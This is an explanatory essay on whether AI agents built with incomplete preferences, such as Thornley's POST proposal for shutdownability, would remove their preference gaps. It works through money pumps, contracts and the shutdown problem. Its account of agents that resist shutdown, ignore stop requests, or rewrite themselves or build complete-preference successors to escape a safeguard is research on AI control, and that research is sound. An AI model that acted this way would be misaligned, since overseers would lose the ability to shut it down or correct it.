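# Whether agents with incomplete preferences would delegate to complete-preference successors

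## What are incomplete preferences, and why would anyone want an AI to have them?

Decision theory, the study of how agents choose and ought to choose, usually assumes that agents have complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. An agent with incomplete preferences has at least one pair of options that it neither ranks nor finds equally good. Economists and philosophers have doubted the completeness assumption since the 1940s, mostly as it applies to humans. More recently, a few AI safety researchers have proposed deliberately giving AI systems incomplete preferences to keep them from resisting shutdown. Critics answer that incomplete preferences are a handicap and that a capable system would get rid of them, perhaps by building a successor with complete preferences and leaving later choices to it. Whether the system's own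 incomplete preferences would give it any reason to do this remains in dispute.

### Indifference and gaps

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of an ice cream shop customer who has no preference between pistachio and mint, but prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. If the customer considered pistachio and mint exactly equally good, they would prefer mint choc chip to pistachio. Yet they may well have no preference between pistachio and mint choc chip either.

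In an example from Thornley's essay *The Shutdown Problem*, someone chooses between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills. Anybody would prefer an envelope with an extra dollar in it, so the lack of preference between the original two is indifference, which any improvement or worsening of either option would break. By contrast, the customer's attitude to pistachio and mint is a preference gap, a lack of preference that persists when one of the options becomes slightly better or worse. Preferences are incomplete when they contain at least one gap.

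No single utility function can represent the customer's preferences over the three flavours. A utility function gives each option a number, and the agent prefers the option with the higher number, so it lacks a preference between two options only when their numbers are equal. Pistachio would then need the same number as both mint and mint choc chip, which would make the two mints equal. But the customer prefers mint choc chip to mint, so mint choc chip needs a higher number. Thornley sees this as a flaw in the representation rather than in the customer, since people have attitudes like this all the time.

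### One function or many

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern utility theory, found it "very dubious" that completeness was an appropriate idealisation, according to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021). In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) called completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning even as a standard for ideally rational agents, and developed a utility theory without it.

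Aumann looked for one utility function that respects every preference the agent does have, giving a higher number to whatever the agent prefers and equal numbers to options it is indifferent between. Such a function also ranks the pairs that the agent leaves uncompared, so it yields a completion, which is a complete ranking that keeps all the agent's existing preferences. This is appealing because, as Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, an agent that maximises the function will never pick an option while preferring another one on offer. But it is impossible to tell from the function alone which comparisons reflect the agent's own preferences and which were added.

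Describing the gaps as well takes several utility functions. Evren credits Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok with finding, in 2004, the conditions under which a set of utility functions captures an agent's incomplete preferences exactly. As McCarthy and colleagues state the rule, the agent prefers X to Y or is indifferent between them if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every function u in the set. If one function assigns X a higher value and another assigns Y a higher value, the agent has a gap between them. Evren likens such an agent to a coalition of people who act only when none of them objects.

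Two functions are enough to represent the ice cream preferences. One scores richness and the other scores freshness, using invented numbers. Each scores a gamble as the average of its possible outcomes' scores, weighted by their probabilities.

| Option | Richness | Freshness |
|---|---|---|
| Pistachio | 3 | 1 |
| Mint | 1 | 2 |
| Mint choc chip | 2 | 3 |
| Coin flip between pistachio and mint | 2 | 1.5 |

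The customer prefers mint choc chip to mint because it scores higher on both richness and freshness. Pistachio is richer than either but less fresh, so the customer has a preferential gap between pistachio and each of the mint flavours.

Averaging the two scores, with some weight on each, produces a completion. With less than a third of the weight on richness, the order is mint choc chip, mint, pistachio. Between a third and two thirds, pistachio moves to second, and above two thirds it comes first. All three orders keep the customer's one original preference, and nothing in the customer's preferences favours one order over the others, so the weights have to come from somewhere else.

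The functions in the set need not be completions. For example, mint choc chip ties with the coin flip on richness alone, but the customer prefers mint choc chip because it scores higher on freshness. Evren shows that sets of this kind typically contain functions that are not completions, which is why a completion of the ice cream preferences needs some weight on both scores.

### Two readings of "no preference"

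An outside observer sees only an agent's choices, and researchers disagree about which choices show that it lacks a preference. Under Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, rejects that definition in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. He says an agent lacks a preference between two options when it won't trade either for the other.

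The two readings differ once the customer is holding a cone. An agent of Wentworth's kind keeps whichever flavor it has, mint or pistachio, when offered the other, while an agent of Thornley's kind sometimes swaps. Thornley objects to Wentworth's reading because some choices have no obvious status quo, as when the customer has just walked in.

Wentworth's reading is also attractive, because in the shutdown case what matters is whether an AI system will spend resources to get its way. Thornley has to connect random choice to that behaviour, and uses the example of a shop that picks the flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavours would not bribe the owner to bias the spin. This is close to obvious for a person but a conjecture for an artificial agent, and Thornley treats it as one in a reply beneath Wentworth's post. The conjecture is that choosing arbitrarily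 between two options and declining to spend resources on either, which go together in human preferences, should go together in trained systems too. The two readings also differ in what happens to an agent in a money pump, a series of choices that leaves it with something it ranks below an option it could have had.

### The shutdown problem

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is difficult because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that wanted its button pressed would also be a problem, since it might misbehave to get it pressed. Current AI systems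 usually stop when told to, but not always. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into the recorded work of AI agents. The seven models they tested failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks, and none complied in every scenario.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the problem is as hard as its literature suggests, at least where the stakes are catastrophic. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares at all about human preferences would take an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing is dangerous, and would see a difference between obeying the request and defying it. Any argument that shutdown is hard to secure must therefore also assume that the agent is badly confused about what people want or largely unconcerned with it. This objection bears more on how often a safeguard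 would be needed than on whether to have one. Thornley presents incomplete preferences as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to align an agent fully and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

### Why neutrality about the button requires a gap

Wentworth argues that the behaviour people want from such an agent already implies incomplete preferences. The argument compares three outcomes. In A1 and A2, nobody presses the button, but the agent achieves its goal better in A2, for example by earning its user two dollars instead of one. In B, somebody presses the button.

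A useful agent will spend resources to turn A1 into A2, so it prefers A2 to A1. An agent that leaves the button alone won't spend resources to move between A1 and B in either direction, so it has no preference between them. The same is true of A2 and B. If the agent's preferences were complete, each lack of preference would be indifference, so A1 would be exactly as good as B, and B exactly as good as A2. A1 would then be as good as A2, which contradicts the agent's preference for A2. So its preferences must be incomplete, with a gap between B and at least one of A1 and A2. The ice cream example has the same structure, with pistachio in the role of B.

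The argument assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z, and likewise for indifference. Wentworth notes that one could give up transitivity instead.

Thornley gives a similar proof about the timing of shutdown. Suppose an agent cares whether it earns one, two, three or four dollars before a late shutdown, and it compares each of these outcomes with some fixed early shutdown. If its preferences are complete, it can be indifferent in at most one of the four comparisons. In the others, it prefers either the late shutdown, which gives it a reason to block the button, or the early one, which gives it a reason to get the button pressed. The more finely an agent distinguishes better results from worse, as a useful agent must, the more such preferences it will have. In a journal article also titled *The shutdown problem*, Thornley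 (2024) proves, under stated conditions, that the agent will act on these preferences. One condition is that the agent plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose a different solution to the shutdown problem. They give the instruction to shut down lexical priority, meaning that no amount of success at the task could outweigh disobeying it. Lexical priority does not itself require incomplete preferences. Their agent prefers whatever the human has just asked for, rather than being neutral about the shutdown button, so the proposal depends on teaching it that preference correctly. They want incomplete preferences because of how AI systems learn from people. Developers commonly train language models on human choices between pairs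 of answers, and the person choosing cannot reply that the two are incomparable. Someone forced to choose between incomparable answers may choose differently on different days and so look irrational to a system learning from the choices. A system that allows for incomplete human preferences would not have to treat this as irrational.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible course of an agent's existence, from start to shutdown, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. Under POST, the agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but lacks a preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

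An agent that earns money for its user and satisfies POST prefers a ten-step trajectory that earns two dollars to a ten-step trajectory that earns one. It has no preference between either of them and an eleven-step trajectory that earns a million. This gap is far wider than any in the ice cream shop example, where Thornley concedes that a handful of raisins in the mint would be enough to make pistachio the clear favourite. Under POST, no improvement or worsening, however large, produces a preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley sees no reason why a gap should have a maximum size.

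POST leaves open what the agent wants among trajectories of the same length. Thornley argues that an agent satisfying POST would allow shutdown even if it cared only about making paperclips, the stock example of a misaligned goal. The main appeal is that developers would only have to instil a simple pattern of choice, not a full set of human values. In deployment, the proposal relies on a further property, Neutrality, which Thornley derives from POST together with other conditions. Neutrality means that the agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability between different shutdown times.

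Training an agent towards POST causes some loss of performance. Thorstad describes a grid game in which an episode lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary trained agent presses the button and collects both coins on the grid. An agent trained towards POST presses it only some of the time and collects fewer coins on average, and the shortfall grows without limit as the designer puts more coins within reach in the longer episode. Some of this loss is intended, since the extra coins come from postponing shutdown. But it counts against the proposal in tasks where the user would have wanted a longer run.

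### Three ways to remove a gap

A system trained to have gaps in its preferences might lose them, or keep them but act like an agent without gaps. It could do the latter by committing in advance to a pattern of choices and following it whatever offers come later. Wentworth worries that an agent could commit to accepting both trades from A1 to B and trades from B to A2, in proportions that leave the button pressed just as often as before.

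It could also rewrite itself, by editing its own code or steering its own training, so that its preferences become one of their completions. Or it could build another agent with complete preferences and let that agent act, while its own preferences stay incomplete. Both routes produce a complete successor, an agent without preference gaps that acts in the original's place. Handing later choices to any successor is delegation. A safeguard against one route may not work against another route. For example, training that makes an agent's preferences hard to alter would stop it from rewriting itself but not from building another agent.

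Soares and colleagues' notion of corrigibility requires an agent to shut down when a button is pressed, and also to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it modifies itself and creates new agents. Thornley sets the second requirement aside to focus on shutdown, so POST places no direct condition on the preferences of any agent that a POST agent might build.

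## How can a gap in its preferences cost an agent something?

Textbooks often introduce the money pump with an agent whose preferences run in a circle. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and a trader who charges a penny for each swap. The agent starts with C and pays to swap it for B, then B for A, then A for C. They end up with what they had at the start and are three pence poorer, although they preferred each thing they got to the thing they gave up.

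Incomplete preferences need not be cyclic, and an agent that has them may never want the trade that leaves it worse off. But its preferences may still allow that trade. Through a series of trades, it can end up with something it ranks below an option it could have had. If it avoids this by refusing to trade, it can miss improvements instead.

### The single-souring money pump

Thornley's ice cream customer prefers mint choc chip to plain mint and has a gap between pistachio and each of the mints. Suppose this customer is holding a mint choc chip cone (option A), and the shop offers to swap it for pistachio (option B). If the customer accepts, the shop then offers to swap the pistachio for plain mint (A-minus, a slightly worse version of A). A customer who accepts both offers goes home with plain mint, when they could have kept the mint choc chip.

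The philosopher Johan Gustafsson discusses this case in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) as the single-souring money pump, a souring being an option made slightly worse. The pump doesn't work on a customer who is indifferent between mint choc chip and pistachio, because that customer would prefer pistachio to plain mint and so turn down the plain mint. It works only if the gap persists when the mint loses its chocolate chips. Gustafsson points out that merely relabelling the indifferences of an agent with complete preferences as gaps would make the agent no easier to exploit.

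Whether the customer loses depends on how they handle a series of choices. A myopic customer judges each choice on its own. They have no preference between mint choc chip and pistachio, so they may take either. If they take the pistachio, they may then swap it for plain mint, because they have no preference between those two either. If they settle each choice by flipping a fair coin, they end up with mint choc chip half the time, pistachio a quarter of the time and plain mint a quarter of the time.

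Looking ahead is not enough to prevent this. Suppose the agent considers all three outcomes at the start and follows maximality, which permits any option unless the agent strictly prefers another available one. It rules out plain mint because it prefers mint choc chip, which is available. It may then aim for pistachio. But if it reconsiders once it has the pistachio, mint choc chip is no longer available, so maximality permits plain mint. Decision theorists call this naive choice, and here the agent is as likely to end up with plain mint as the myopic agent is.

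A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them. It foresees that if it swaps its mint choc chip for pistachio, it might then keep the pistachio, which it does not prefer to mint choc chip, or swap it for plain mint, which it likes less than mint choc chip. Gustafsson argues that it should keep the mint choc chip, because the first swap has a possible downside and no upside.

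A resolute agent makes a plan and sticks to it. It plans to end up with either mint choc chip or pistachio, and if the plan is pistachio, it turns down the plain mint when the time comes. The philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed this idea, described it as cooperation between a person's present and future selves. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) contrasts this with sophisticated choice, which corresponds to a non-cooperative game between those selves, and treats the psychological feasibility of resolute choice as a fundamental problem.

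If every agent flips a fair coin whenever its preferences leave a choice open, the chances are as follows.

| Type of agent | Mint choc chip (A) | Pistachio (B) | Plain mint (A-minus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic or naive | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Sophisticated, following Gustafsson's advice | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Resolute | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Missing out on chocolate chips is a small loss, but an agent that satisfies POST could lose much more. It has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, no matter how much worse one of them becomes. For example, A could be a ten-step trajectory that earns the user a million dollars, B an eleven-step trajectory that earns fifty dollars, and A-minus a ten-step trajectory that earns one dollar. A myopic agent would still end up with the one dollar a quarter of the time.

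### Forced losses and possible losses

Gustafsson distinguishes between money pumps that force a loss and those that only permit one. In a forcing pump, rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. In a non-forcing pump, the agent may rationally go along at every step, but at some step it could just as rationally decline. The single-souring pump is non-forcing, so the shop can't rely on it for profit. The customer might keep the pistachio, and then the shop has only exchanged one cone for another.

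The agent can still lose even if nobody can count on profiting from it. Sami Petersen therefore defines two standards in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). An agent is unexploitable if no money pump can force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. The customer who flips coins is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

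Petersen also proves that gaps alone can't make a myopic agent exploitable when it knows what each choice leads to. The proof assumes only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Forcing a myopic agent from one option to a worse one requires a strict preference at every step, and these preferences would form a cycle with its preference for the original option. A myopic agent with gaps may therefore still end up with a worse option, but the gaps alone can't force it to.

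That risk can be larger than in the single-souring pump. Gustafsson describes another pump, due to the economist Peter Hammond, in which both options have soured versions. Suppose the shop has two counters and the customer can visit only one. One counter sells mint choc chip and half-melted pistachio. The other sells fresh pistachio and plain mint. The customer has a gap between the two cones at each counter, so at either one they may pick a worse version of a flavour than the other counter sells. If they choose both the counter and the cone by coin flip, they do this half the time. Foresight doesn't help, because both counters carry the same risk. A resolute customer avoids the risk by settling on mint choc chip or fresh pistachio before picking a counter.

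### A pump that forces a loss on a cautious planner

With the pumps so far, an agent could avoid a loss by luck. Gustafsson's main argument that rational agents must have complete preferences uses the Precaution Money Pump, which removes that possibility. It exploits the caution that saved the sophisticated agent in the single-souring pump.

In the ice cream example, the customer again starts with mint choc chip, and the gap between it and pistachio remains even if either one costs a penny or two more. The shop makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as the customer accepts one. A customer who refuses all four goes home with mint choc chip and pays nothing. The sophisticated customer reasons backward from the last offer.

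| Offer | Result of accepting | Expected result of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Pistachio, a penny poorer | Mint choc chip | Either |
| Third | Pistachio | Mint choc chip, or pistachio and a penny poorer | Accept |
| Second | Mint choc chip, two pence poorer | Pistachio | Either |
| First | Mint choc chip, a penny poorer | Pistachio, or mint choc chip and two pence poorer | Accept |

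At the third offer, refusing might lead to paying a penny for pistachio that the customer could have had free, and it can't lead to anything they prefer to free pistachio. So they would accept. At the first offer, refusing might lead to paying two pence to keep the mint choc chip, and it can't lead to anything they prefer to keeping it for a penny. So they accept, and pay a penny to keep a cone they could have kept for nothing. If the gap is robust to small sums of money, Gustafsson adds, an exploiter can chain such offers together. The agent must then either pay a large sum to be left alone or face a long run of offers.

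A myopic customer does better at the start, because they see no point in paying to keep what they have. They refuse the first two offers and flip a coin on each later offer. Half the time they get free pistachio, a quarter of the time they keep the mint choc chip, and a quarter of the time they pay a penny for pistachio that was free one offer earlier. A resolute customer plans to leave with either cone without paying, and does so.

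The money pump works only if the preferential gap remains when either option is made slightly worse. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this, because if two options are hard enough to compare that the gap remains after a small loss to one, it should also remain after a small loss to the other. A POST agent meets this condition by design.

One might reply that the customer controls what they do at the fourth offer, so they can safely refuse the third by deciding not to pay for pistachio later. Gustafsson responds by returning to the single-souring pump and asking which choice was the mistake when someone ends up with plain mint. It can't have been taking plain mint over pistachio, since mint choc chip was no longer available and the customer had no preference between the two that remained. So the mistake was giving up the mint choc chip. He argues that whether a choice is rational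 can't depend on what the agent goes on to do, so giving up the mint choc chip was a mistake even for a customer who then keeps the pistachio.

Gustafsson also doesn't think it helps if the customer is certain to follow a tie-breaking rule, such as always keeping the pistachio. The rule would help only if breaking it were irrational, and he holds that rational choice depends only on the options still ahead. A resolute agent rejects that principle, because it turns down plain mint because of a plan it made when mint choc chip was still available. Most of the dispute about resolute choice is over whether an agent may do this.

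Some sophisticated agents are less cautious than Gustafsson's. Working backwards gives no answer when the agent has no preference between its later options, so it needs another rule for those cases. Petersen describes a procedure from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which the agent considers each way it might settle a later choice, solves the whole problem on that assumption, and picks its favourite solution. This agent can find a route through the four offers that ends with a free mint choc chip. But Petersen proves that some agents using this procedure can still fall into a non-forcing pump if they compare their options by strong maximality, a stricter variant of maximality proposed by the philosopher Richard Bradley.

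Gustafsson has since proposed a behavioural money pump for completeness. Thornley cites it and the pumps in the book, and accepts that some agents with incomplete preferences are liable to pay for an option they could have had for free.

### Getting stuck

An agent that can't rank its options might also fail to choose at all. This worry underlies a common defence of completeness, which *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) quotes as "people, in the end, make choices". The defence infers that, since people do choose, they must have preferences that settle which option they pick.

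A gap in its preferences leaves an agent unable to choose only if the agent insists on an option at least as good as every other. Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which lie in different directions. If the mule insisted on such an option, it would stay where it was and starve. A mule that follows maximality may choose any option as long as it prefers no available alternative. It prefers both the hay and the water to standing still, and prefers neither to the other, so it may pick either one. An observer who sees it reach the hay can't conclude that it ranks hay above water. *Constructive Decision Theory* lists several reasons why a comparison might stay unresolved, including a lack of time and the computation required, and none of them prevents an agent from picking.

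An agent can also get stuck by favouring what it already has. Under the veto rule, it accepts a trade only if it strictly prefers the new option to the one it holds. The mule could still walk to the hay, which it prefers to having nothing, but it would not then give up the hay for the water. Agents that lack preferences in Wentworth's sense behave like this, because they won't trade in either direction.

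The veto rule protects an agent from the single-souring pump, since a customer who follows it never gives up the mint choc chip. It also protects against the Precaution Money Pump, because the customer refuses all four offers. More generally, an agent that follows the rule accepts only trades that improve on what it has, so if its preferences are transitive, it can't end up with anything it ranks below what it started with.

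When the single-souring pump runs in reverse, a preference gap can leave an agent with something worse than it could have had. Suppose the shop offers a customer pistachio in exchange for their plain mint, and a customer who accepts can then swap the pistachio for mint choc chip. Under the veto rule, the customer refuses the pistachio and keeps the plain mint, although accepting both trades would have brought them mint choc chip, which they prefer to plain mint. A myopic customer who flips coins keeps the plain mint half the time, and gets the pistachio and the mint choc chip a quarter of the time each. A resolute customer never keeps the plain mint.

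If an agent with gaps in its preferences makes its choices one at a time, it can refuse to switch options and miss improvements, or switch and risk ending up worse off than it started. An agent that follows the veto rule can sometimes recover the missed gains by signing a randomised contract in advance, which is the main reason some researchers think it would want to complete its preferences.

Economists have used similar rules to describe people. Thornley lists Truman Bewley, and Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok, among those whose agents stick with the status quo when they lack a preference. In Bewley's theory, the agent is unsure of the probabilities, so it considers a range of them and leaves the status quo only for an option that does better under every one. In Masatlioglu and Ok's 2005 theory, the agent judges by several criteria and moves only to an option that beats the status quo on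 all of them. Michael Mandler, who like Bewley denies that rationality requires completeness, has argued that agents with incomplete preferences can reasonably stick with the status quo.

Designers of an AI system with a shutdown button want some of this inertia, because it keeps the agent from meddling with the button. But a POST agent that followed the veto rule would also refuse any route to a better ten-step trajectory that passed through an eleven-step one.

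### Would an AI system repair the weakness?

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI system would look for weaknesses of this sort in itself and remove them, because they waste resources it could use for its goals. Thornley cites him for the worry that agents with incomplete preferences would notice they were vulnerable to money pumps and complete their preferences before anyone took advantage.

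*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) quotes a related claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, that an agent which avoids a certain set of self-destructive behaviours will behave as if it had a utility function. As an exercise, Yudkowsky suggests taking an agent whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility and working out how to pump money from it, or how to offer it money that it would pass up. The single-souring pump sometimes takes money from a myopic customer who picks at random. Run in reverse, it offers money that a customer who follows the veto rule will pass up.

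Thornley points out that philosophers usually conclude from money pumps that rational agents must satisfy some condition, such as completeness, while AI safety researchers conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. Both conclusions depend on substantive assumptions, so neither is a theorem, and Thornley thinks that one assumption behind the argument for completeness is probably false.

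Gustafsson's argument in particular gives limited support to a prediction about AI systems. He says that he does not assume anyone is likely to face a money pump, and that his argument against cyclic preferences, which has the same form, is not meant to show that avoiding them is useful. Omohundro's prediction depends on both how likely money pumps are and whether avoiding them is useful. An agent would have a reason to repair itself only if it expected to face such choices often enough, or to lose enough when it did, to justify the trouble. A POST agent could lose a lot each time, and ordinary circumstances can present the same options in the same order even without a swindler.

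The trouble might also be slight. Gustafsson compares an agent with complete preferences to a calculator, which works out sums when asked instead of storing them all. An agent could likewise have a procedure for ranking any two options as they come up, without ranking them all in advance. The ice cream customer would need only fixed weights on richness and freshness.

But completing its preferences is only one way for the agent to avoid ending up with plain mint when it could have had mint choc chip. It could also keep its gaps and become resolute, meaning that it sticks to its plans. To predict that it would complete its preferences, we need a further reason why it would choose that over becoming resolute.

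## Why might an agent gain by completing its preferences?

Nate Soares offered one reason, which John Wentworth and David Lorell developed in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). An agent that follows the veto rule turns down some trades that would together serve it well. Wentworth and Lorell argue that it could expect to do better, by the preferences it already has, if it bound itself in advance to a more complete ranking. This holds even if nobody is trying to exploit the agent, since the gain comes from ordinary offers.

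### A committee that keeps what it has

Wentworth used to think that gaps in an agent's preferences did it no harm. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he imagined an agent that prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. This agent never pays for a series of trades that leaves it with the pizza it started with.

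He modelled it as a committee of two. One member cares only about whether the pizza has pepperoni and the other only about whether it has mushroom, and the committee accepts a change only if it makes neither member worse off. He called the members subagents, meaning parts of a system that can be treated as agents themselves. He argued that any preferences without cycles fit some committee of this kind, in which every member has a utility function and can block a change. A committee with one member is enough to represent complete preferences.

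Wentworth's example was financial markets. Traders as a group are very hard to exploit, yet economists have found that a market does not in general behave as if it had a utility function. The trades it accepts depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on what has happened before. The traders won't give one another wealth to undo this, so the market keeps whatever distribution it has reached. Wentworth concluded that a committee was a better model than a single utility maximiser wherever competition or evolution had only weeded out exploitable systems.

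### The gains a committee passes up

Soares replied that capable members would find ways around their own vetoes. He set this out in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), a reconstruction of an argument he had with Wentworth. Wentworth has said that the dialogue does not misrepresent his views in any important way.

Suppose a market consists of two traders, Alice and Bob. Alice refuses a deal in which she would lose one pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms. Bob then refuses a deal in which Alice would gain three peppers and he would lose two mushrooms. If they had taken both deals, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have ended up where he started. Nobody can pump resources out of this market, but it misses a sure gain.

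Soares's solution is for Alice and Bob to accept both deals, and then for Alice to give Bob one of her two extra peppers. Even if they couldn't compensate each other, they could agree beforehand on which offers to accept. Suppose they know they will get one of two equally likely offers, either a million dollars for Alice at a cost of one dollar to Bob, or the reverse. If each vetoes the offer that costs them a dollar, they get nothing, but if they agree to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain about half a million dollars.

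The traders still have to decide how to share the gains. Their utility functions can't settle this, because each function's scale is arbitrary, so one trader's units don't convert into another's. Soares answers that the traders also need some idea of what each of them considers fair. Wentworth was largely persuaded, but pointed out that no such bargain exists between the pancreas and the thalamus over the body's energy supply. Soares agreed that many existing systems are even worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps. His prediction covers agents clever enough to see the gain and motivated enough to arrange it, and he expects very powerful AI systems to be like that.

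### The pizza contract

Neither of them took the matter further until Thornley entered the incomplete-preferences proposal in the AI Alignment Awards contest. That proposal is in trouble if capable agents tend to complete their preferences, so Wentworth and Lorell wrote out the argument. In their example, John and David have to agree on one pizza, with these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
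|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both like sausage best and cheese least, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They disagree about anchovy, which David ranks above pepperoni and John ranks below mushroom. Under the veto rule, they swap pizzas only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they therefore have a preference gap between anchovy and mushroom, and the gap remains when pepperoni replaces mushroom.

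If John and David have a mushroom pizza, they refuse to swap it for anchovy because John objects. If they have anchovy, they refuse to swap it for pepperoni because David objects. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and the two trades together would get them there. So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which John agrees not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy and, in return, David agrees not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

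Wentworth and Lorell imagine that the pair gets three random offers. Suppose that they start with cheese and that each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings other than cheese. An offer of the topping they already have changes nothing. The 64 equally likely sequences of offers end as follows.

| Final pizza | Sequences without the contract | Sequences with the contract |
|---|---|---|
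| Mushroom | 4 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 7 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 |

Summed over all 64 sequences, John's utility rises by 7 points and David's by 1, so both have a reason to sign, though David's is slight.

### Drawing lots

With other odds, the same contract would leave David worse off. Suppose the pair has a 0.2 chance of holding mushroom and being offered anchovy, and a 0.8 chance of holding anchovy and being offered pepperoni, with no further offers. David can expect to give way four times as often as John. The table shows the chance of ending up with each pizza and each person's expected utility.

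| Who gives up their veto | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| John only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| David only | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| John always, David a quarter of the time | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

If one or both of them simply give up their vetoes, someone ends up worse off. Only the randomised contract leaves both better off. Under this contract, they draw a random number as soon as they sign, and David gives up his veto with probability one quarter. The 0.2 chance of mushroom becomes a chance of anchovy, and a quarter of the 0.8 chance of anchovy, also 0.2, becomes a chance of pepperoni. The total chance of anchovy therefore stays at 0.8, and the chance of mushroom has in effect become a chance of pepperoni.

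Wentworth and Lorell use the intermediate value theorem to show that suitable probabilities exist in general. By this theorem, a quantity that changes continuously from one value to another passes through every value in between. Let p be the probability that John gives up his veto and q the probability that David gives up his. The chance of anchovy is then 0.2p + 0.8(1 − q), which changes continuously with p and q. Without a contract, it is 0.8. If both are certain to give way, it is 0.2, which is too low, so David should give way less often. With p fixed at 1, lowering q from 1 to 0 raises the chance of anchovy from 0.2 to 1, so it must pass through 0.8, which it does when q is 0.25.

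If the odds were reversed, with mushroom at 0.8 and anchovy at 0.2, giving up both vetoes would produce too much anchovy. David would instead always give way and John would a quarter of the time, so only a quarter of the mushroom would turn into pepperoni. The method also works when offers come one after another. In the example with three offers, John always gives way and David does so two thirds of the time. On average, anchovy is then still the outcome of 9 of the 64 sequences, while mushroom falls from 4 to 1 and pepperoni rises from 14 to 17.

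Other contracts could also suit both of them. If the odds are 0.2 and 0.8 and John always gives way, both gain as long as David gives way with a probability between one eighth and one half. John would like that probability to be higher, and David would like it to be lower. One quarter is special because its benefits don't depend on how strongly either of them likes any topping. It only moves probability from mushroom to pepperoni, so it benefits anyone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom. An agent with incomplete preferences has no single set of utilities, but this contract is an improvement under every set that fits its preferences.

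### From contracts to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if there are three options such that the agent prefers one to another and has no preference between either of these and the third. Three such options reveal a preference gap. Here the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has no preference between either and anchovy. The ice cream customer's and a POST agent's preferences are also strongly incomplete.

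They then claim that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can add preferences at random, as John and David do, and so move some probability from a worse option to a better one. They also claim that preferences that are not strongly incomplete already fit a utility function.

The proof of the claim about utility functions starts with each option in its own group, then merges two groups whenever the agent has no preference between some member of one and some member of the other. Suppose the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom, which is in a different group, and has no preference between pepperoni and olive. The agent must have a preference between olive and mushroom, since otherwise olive would be unranked against both pepperoni and mushroom, and the preferences would be strongly incomplete. It can't prefer mushroom to olive, because it would then also prefer pepperoni to olive. So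 it prefers olive to mushroom. Repeating this step shows that the agent prefers everything in one group to everything in the other. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function.

Together, these claims imply that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. An agent with such preferences can keep finding commitments that improve its prospects by its own standards until it behaves like a utility maximiser. As Wentworth and Lorell put it, "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization".

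With odds of 0.2 and 0.8, the pair draws the complete ranking a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, David keeps his veto, and the pair still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. But both now rank above mushroom and below sausage, so with these five toppings the pair behaves as if they were tied. If the menu also had a slightly better pepperoni pizza that David still ranked below anchovy, the pair would prefer it to the ordinary pepperoni but have no preference between either one and anchovy, so they could look for another contract.

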